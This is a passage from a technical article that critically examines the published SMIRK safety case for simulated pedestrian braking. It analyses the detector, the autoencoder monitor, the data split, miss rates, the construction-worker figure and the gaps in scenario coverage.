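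Distance from the training data would be a poor guide to these hazards if a tester measured it separately for images and instructions. A view of a parked car and an instruction to reverse are both familiar, but the instruction is dangerous when a person is behind the car. A trace taken after the model has combined image and text might reflect this danger, but only if that combination was unusual in the training data. If the data included many examples of cars reversing towards people who then stepped aside, the most dangerous input could have a low surprise value.

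One of the claims about SimLingo is still that it processes the camera's information properly. If a model like this doesn't produce boxes, its developers can't support the claim with a rate of missed boxes. They could ask the model questions about the scene, but a correct answer wouldn't show that it used the information to drive. To test that, they could add a pedestrian to a simulated scene and check whether the car's path changes, then repeat the test with the pedestrian at different distances and in different light.

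## A published safety case for pedestrian braking, examined

SMIRK is an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a commercial driving simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published a complete safety case for the part that recognises pedestrians. They followed the AMLAS guidance, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and released the code, images and test results, so outsiders can check what a measure of distance from the training data contributed.

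The safety case is limited to a very small operational design domain. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

SMIRK uses reconstruction error in a runtime monitor, so its results are relevant to the assumption behind distance coverage that a perception module is more likely to fail on unusual inputs. SMIRK does not use distance to compute coverage.

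### From the radar to the brakes

When the radar detects an object ahead, SMIRK calculates the time to collision, assuming the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If that time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small object detector with about 7.5 million parameters. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, just within the 80-metre range in most of SMIRK's requirements.

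If the detector finds a pedestrian, the monitor stretches the part of the image inside the bounding box to a standard shape and sends it through an autoencoder, which compresses it to 1,024 numbers and then reconstructs it. The monitor rejects the detection if the mean squared difference between the input and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004. If the detection is accepted and also passes some fixed rules, for instance that a pedestrian can't be in midair, SMIRK brakes at full power.

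Rejecting a detection therefore prevents braking. Borg and colleagues justify this by how they rated two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that isn't a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the driver can do nothing, and people may die. This rating makes sense on a busy road but is harder to understand on a road without other traffic.

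The team first gave the monitor's autoencoder the whole image, which worked well for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog. But a strange object changed the error too little to be detected, because most of the image still showed the same road. Using only the image inside the box solved that problem, but this version may not detect when the car leaves its operational design domain.

### Requirements and data

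The safety case requires a detection rate of 93%, which Borg and colleagues took from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked in simulation. It also limits how often the detector may miss pedestrians or report false ones, and earlier research inspired those limits. Borg and colleagues did not derive any of these figures from a tolerable rate of injury, so meeting them doesn't show how much risk remains.

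A table in the safety case links these requirements to data requirements. For example, the images must include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain, at distances from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from standing still to 15 km/h. The requirement that limits misses in successive images is not linked to any data requirement.

Scripts generated the images while the car was stationary. Each of eight human figures appears in 616 scenarios that vary in the pedestrian's speed, direction and starting point. Five simple shapes, with 20 scenarios each, represent objects that are not pedestrians. The team divided the figures and shapes among three data sets.

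| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

Because of this split, the tests use only figures that the detector has never seen. Engineers from a company that did not develop the detector led the verification, which also makes the results more credible.

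But the split also weakens the argument about the data. The safety case claims that each of the three sets is sufficient, but only the three sets together include every type of pedestrian. The training images show three adults, none of them in work clothes, and no children. The whole collection can therefore appear to meet a data requirement even if the network learned from a much narrower part of it.

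### What the monitor changed

The next table compares the detector on its own with the detector and monitor together, on the verification data.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed detections within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
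| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the monitor, the detector produced 330 false positives within 80 metres and failed the requirement on them. The monitor reduced the number to 23, and nearly all those it removed were geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues say that pyramids and children accounted for roughly equal shares of the 330, but their breakdown by figure implies that only about 25 involved a person. The equal shares fit the total over all distances, which includes many badly placed boxes around the child more than 80 metres away.

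This result supports the use of distance. The team had set the detector's minimum confidence score to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on the development data. The rate was two to four times as high on shapes that the detector had never seen, and the monitor rejected all of them. However, the verification data contain only 40 scenarios with shapes, and a cube is much easier to tell from a person than a deer or a road sign is. The paper also doesn't compare the monitor with the simpler remedy of raising the minimum confidence score.

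The monitor also rejected real pedestrians. Together, the detector and monitor found 84,085 of the 87,012 pedestrians within 50 metres and missed 2,927, compared with 165 missed without the monitor. One of the paper's tables gives 2,972 misses, but that is the figure for the 80-metre range. The miss rate of 3.2% is about 18 times the rate without the monitor, but less than half the permitted 7%.

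The requirement on successive images is the one most closely related to braking in time. In 99% of sequences of five images, which last half a second at ten images a second, the detector must miss a pedestrian in at most one image. With the monitor, 2.3% of sequences contained two or more misses. The paper counts this as a pass because its results table uses a limit of 3%, but it fails the written requirement, which sets the limit at 1%. The detector without the monitor would have met both limits.

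The misses also came in clusters. If the 2,972 misses within 80 metres had been independent, about 0.4% of the sequences would have contained two or more. The actual share was about six times as high.

### The construction worker

The extra misses were very unevenly divided among the three figures in the verification data. The table counts misses at all distances.

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor | Added by the monitor |
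|---|---|---|---|
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 2,546 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 | 203 |

The paper labels the first two rows "male" and "female", but each contains only one figure, so the difference is little evidence about men and women in general. In the internal test, which had one man and one woman in ordinary clothes, the monitor added 10 misses for him and 11 for her. The worker's clothing is the most likely explanation, because the training data contained two men but nobody dressed for construction work.

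The detector missed him in fewer than one image in a thousand, slightly less often than it missed the woman. The monitor correctly measured that he looked different from the people in the training images, but this difference did not make the detector fail. A tester who used reconstruction error to find likely failures would have picked the figure that the detector handled best.

The complete system probably misses the worker within 50 metres more often than the 7% limit allows. Of the 2,927 misses in that range, 249 were of the child and at most 87 were of the woman, so at least 2,591 were of the worker. If he and the woman appear in equal numbers of images, the system missed him in more than 8% of the images that show him within 50 metres. The limit applies to the average over all pedestrian figures, but under another requirement the system must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance.

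Borg and colleagues examined the child more closely, as the most difficult case, and found that the system met the requirements. With the monitor running, however, the system missed the child in only 0.81% of images within 50 metres, about a tenth of the worker's rate. They chose several of their subgroups for reasons of fairness, and the breakdown exposed the worker's higher miss rate, but their discussion of the results doesn't address it.

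Comparing the two test sets shows that the internal test revealed little about the monitor. The counts in the next table cover the range within 80 metres.

| | Internal test | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| False positives removed by the monitor | 431 | 307 |
| Correct detections rejected by the monitor | 20 | 2,762 |
| Share of these rejections that were justified | 96% | 10% |

Both tests used the same detector, autoencoder and threshold, and only the figures and shapes differed. A developer who had seen only the internal results would have concluded that the monitor had almost no downside.

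These percentages also depend on how many images contain pedestrians and how many contain other objects. On a real road, radar may pick up far more signs, posts and animals than people, which would raise the share of justified rejections. The safety case doesn't quantify these frequencies or the severity of each kind of error, so it doesn't show whether the monitor reduces risk.

### Distance to the pedestrian

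All 2,762 added misses lie within 50 metres of the car. At 70 km/h, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, the car needs about 37 metres to stop. If a pedestrian has been visible from far away, SMIRK should be braking before the car comes within 50 metres. These misses matter more when a pedestrian steps into the road late or the car is moving more slowly. At 36 km/h, for instance, the radar triggers the camera check only when the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead.

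Because the operational design domain allows only one object at a time, SMIRK applies the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly" and ignores an object after rejecting it once. A single rejection of a pedestrian therefore means the car never brakes for that person. Without this policy, the monitor might accept the next image a tenth of a second later, by which time a car at 36 km/h would have travelled one metre. The tests on separate images don't measure this effect, so the 3.2% doesn't show how often SMIRK would fail to brake.

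The team switched the monitor off at distances below 10 metres because the reconstruction errors of cylinders and pedestrians overlapped too much there for any threshold to separate them. Borg and colleagues attribute the overlap to the small number of close-up images in the training data. A high reconstruction error may therefore mean only that the developers collected few similar images, even if the scene is ordinary. With the monitor off at close range, a car driving slower than 9 km/h never uses it, because the four-second limit then lies within 10 metres.

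The monitor could not help where the detector was weakest, because a missed person has no box for the monitor to examine. Beyond 80 metres, the detector missed the child in 24% of the images. It also missed 16% of people who were partly outside the image, some of whom may have been entering from the side and about to step in front of the car. There were 165 of these misses, the same number that the detector alone made within 50 metres, so they are probably the same images.

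### Twenty-five scenarios

To test the complete system, Borg and colleagues described encounters with pedestrians by six attributes: starting point, distance ahead, appearance, walking speed, direction and the car's speed. The chosen values form

3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430

combinations. A software tool selected 25 scenarios, and the paper says that these cover every pair of values. That is impossible. Six appearances and five directions form 30 pairs, and each scenario can contain only one of them. The published list contains 21.

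The nine missing pairs all involve a pedestrian who moves straight towards the car or straight away from it. In the list, these directions occur only with a start in the centre of the road. The team could have had a good reason for that, since somebody who starts beside the road and walks parallel to it never enters the car's path. But this reason doesn't explain the missing pairs, because a construction worker can also walk towards the car along the centre of the road. Neither the paper nor RISE's *SMIRK*, the project page of the research institute that maintains the code, mentions any exclusions.

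The 13 scenarios with shapes have a larger gap. The paper says they also cover every pair of values, but none includes a stationary object or one that starts on the road, although the team had listed both values. A box lying still in the lane would be one of the simplest tests for ghost braking.

In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK began to brake as soon as the radar reported a possible collision. Two scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before it hit them. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s after starting at 16 m/s. Both count as passes because the test criterion was that SMIRK starts to brake.

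Borg and colleagues note that the car barely slowed down in the second case. The short distance doesn't fully explain this. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit the woman at about 6 m/s. Even with a reaction time of half a second, its speed would have fallen below 12 m/s. Perhaps the radar reported her late. The published delay of zero wouldn't show a late report, because it counts only the time between the radar's report and the braking. This was also the only scenario in which somebody moved straight towards the car, a direction that is missing for the other five figures.

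The team repeated the pedestrian scenarios with the numerical values randomly changed by up to 10%, and SMIRK again passed them all. Even if all 50 runs were independent random draws from operation, they would show only that, with 95% confidence, SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than 5.8% of encounters. The construction worker appears in eight runs. If the monitor wrongly stopped SMIRK from braking for him in 8% of encounters, the system would still pass all eight about half the time.

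### The safety argument and its limits

The main claim of the safety case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain. One branch of the argument covers the detector's requirements, data, training and tests. The other covers its use in the complete system, including the response to erroneous inputs and outputs. This second branch relies on the monitor to reject unusual inputs, and treats leaving control with the driver as an acceptable response.

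This is reasonable for a cube on the road, but it makes the rejected construction worker's safety depend on an attentive driver. The safety case rates the driver's ability to avoid such a collision as high because the driver can brake. It gives no evidence about how often drivers would brake in time, and the operator in the Tempe crash was looking at her phone.

Borg and colleagues discuss several other limits. Hardly anything varies in the simulated scenes except the clouds, so the detector is exposed to very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, simpler one, and more realistic signatures might have changed the system test results. The team believes the requirements would carry over to a real car, but expects the work on data and deployment to change most. It is also unclear how the argument would change in a car with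 several assistance systems that affect each other.

The team also found that false positives were hard to interpret. If the detector draws a box around a real pedestrian but the IoU is only 0.3, the test counts the box as a false positive, even though braking would be correct. The team had to explain this repeatedly to its own members. An assessor who reads only the totals could easily mistake these false positives for ghost braking.

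The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team largely removed the record of which partner contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens the validity of their work. The project page forbids any use of SMIRK in real vehicles. It also says that the team followed the 2019 SOTIF specification but simply assumed that the development met ISO 26262.

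### Use since 2022

Borg and colleagues hoped that others would extend the operational design domain, move SMIRK to other simulators and use it to compare test methods. They also warned that research funding rarely pays for maintenance. Ecosyste.ms' *smirk*, an automatically compiled record of the code repository, lists version 0.99 from June 2022 as the release. When the record was last updated, the code had not changed for more than two years. The software requires versions of Python and TensorFlow from around 2020, which makes it harder to run today.

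AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* offers the original 4,928 pedestrian scenarios and a newer collection, MoreSMIRK, which adds crossings by several pedestrians. Researchers have used the newer scenes as a dictionary for classifying more than 150 videos of real crossings, including groups that merge or split up. They suggest that a vehicle could use the same method to recognise out-of-distribution situations. This would measure how unusual the pedestrians' movements are, whereas SMIRK's autoencoder measures how unusual a single picture of one pedestrian is.

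MoreSMIRK extends the scenes but not the safety case, and the safety case's monitor depends on there being only one object. With two pedestrians, SMIRK would have to track which one it had rejected. Otherwise, its policy of ignoring rejected objects could stop it from braking for the other pedestrian.

With the original images, researchers could also compare distance measures directly by computing surprise from the detector's own internal values for the woman, the child and the construction worker. If surprise predicts errors better than reconstruction error does, the worker's surprise should be about as low as the woman's, because the detector recognises both almost equally well. Researchers could also add some images of the worker to the autoencoder's training data and count how many of the 2,546 extra misses disappear.
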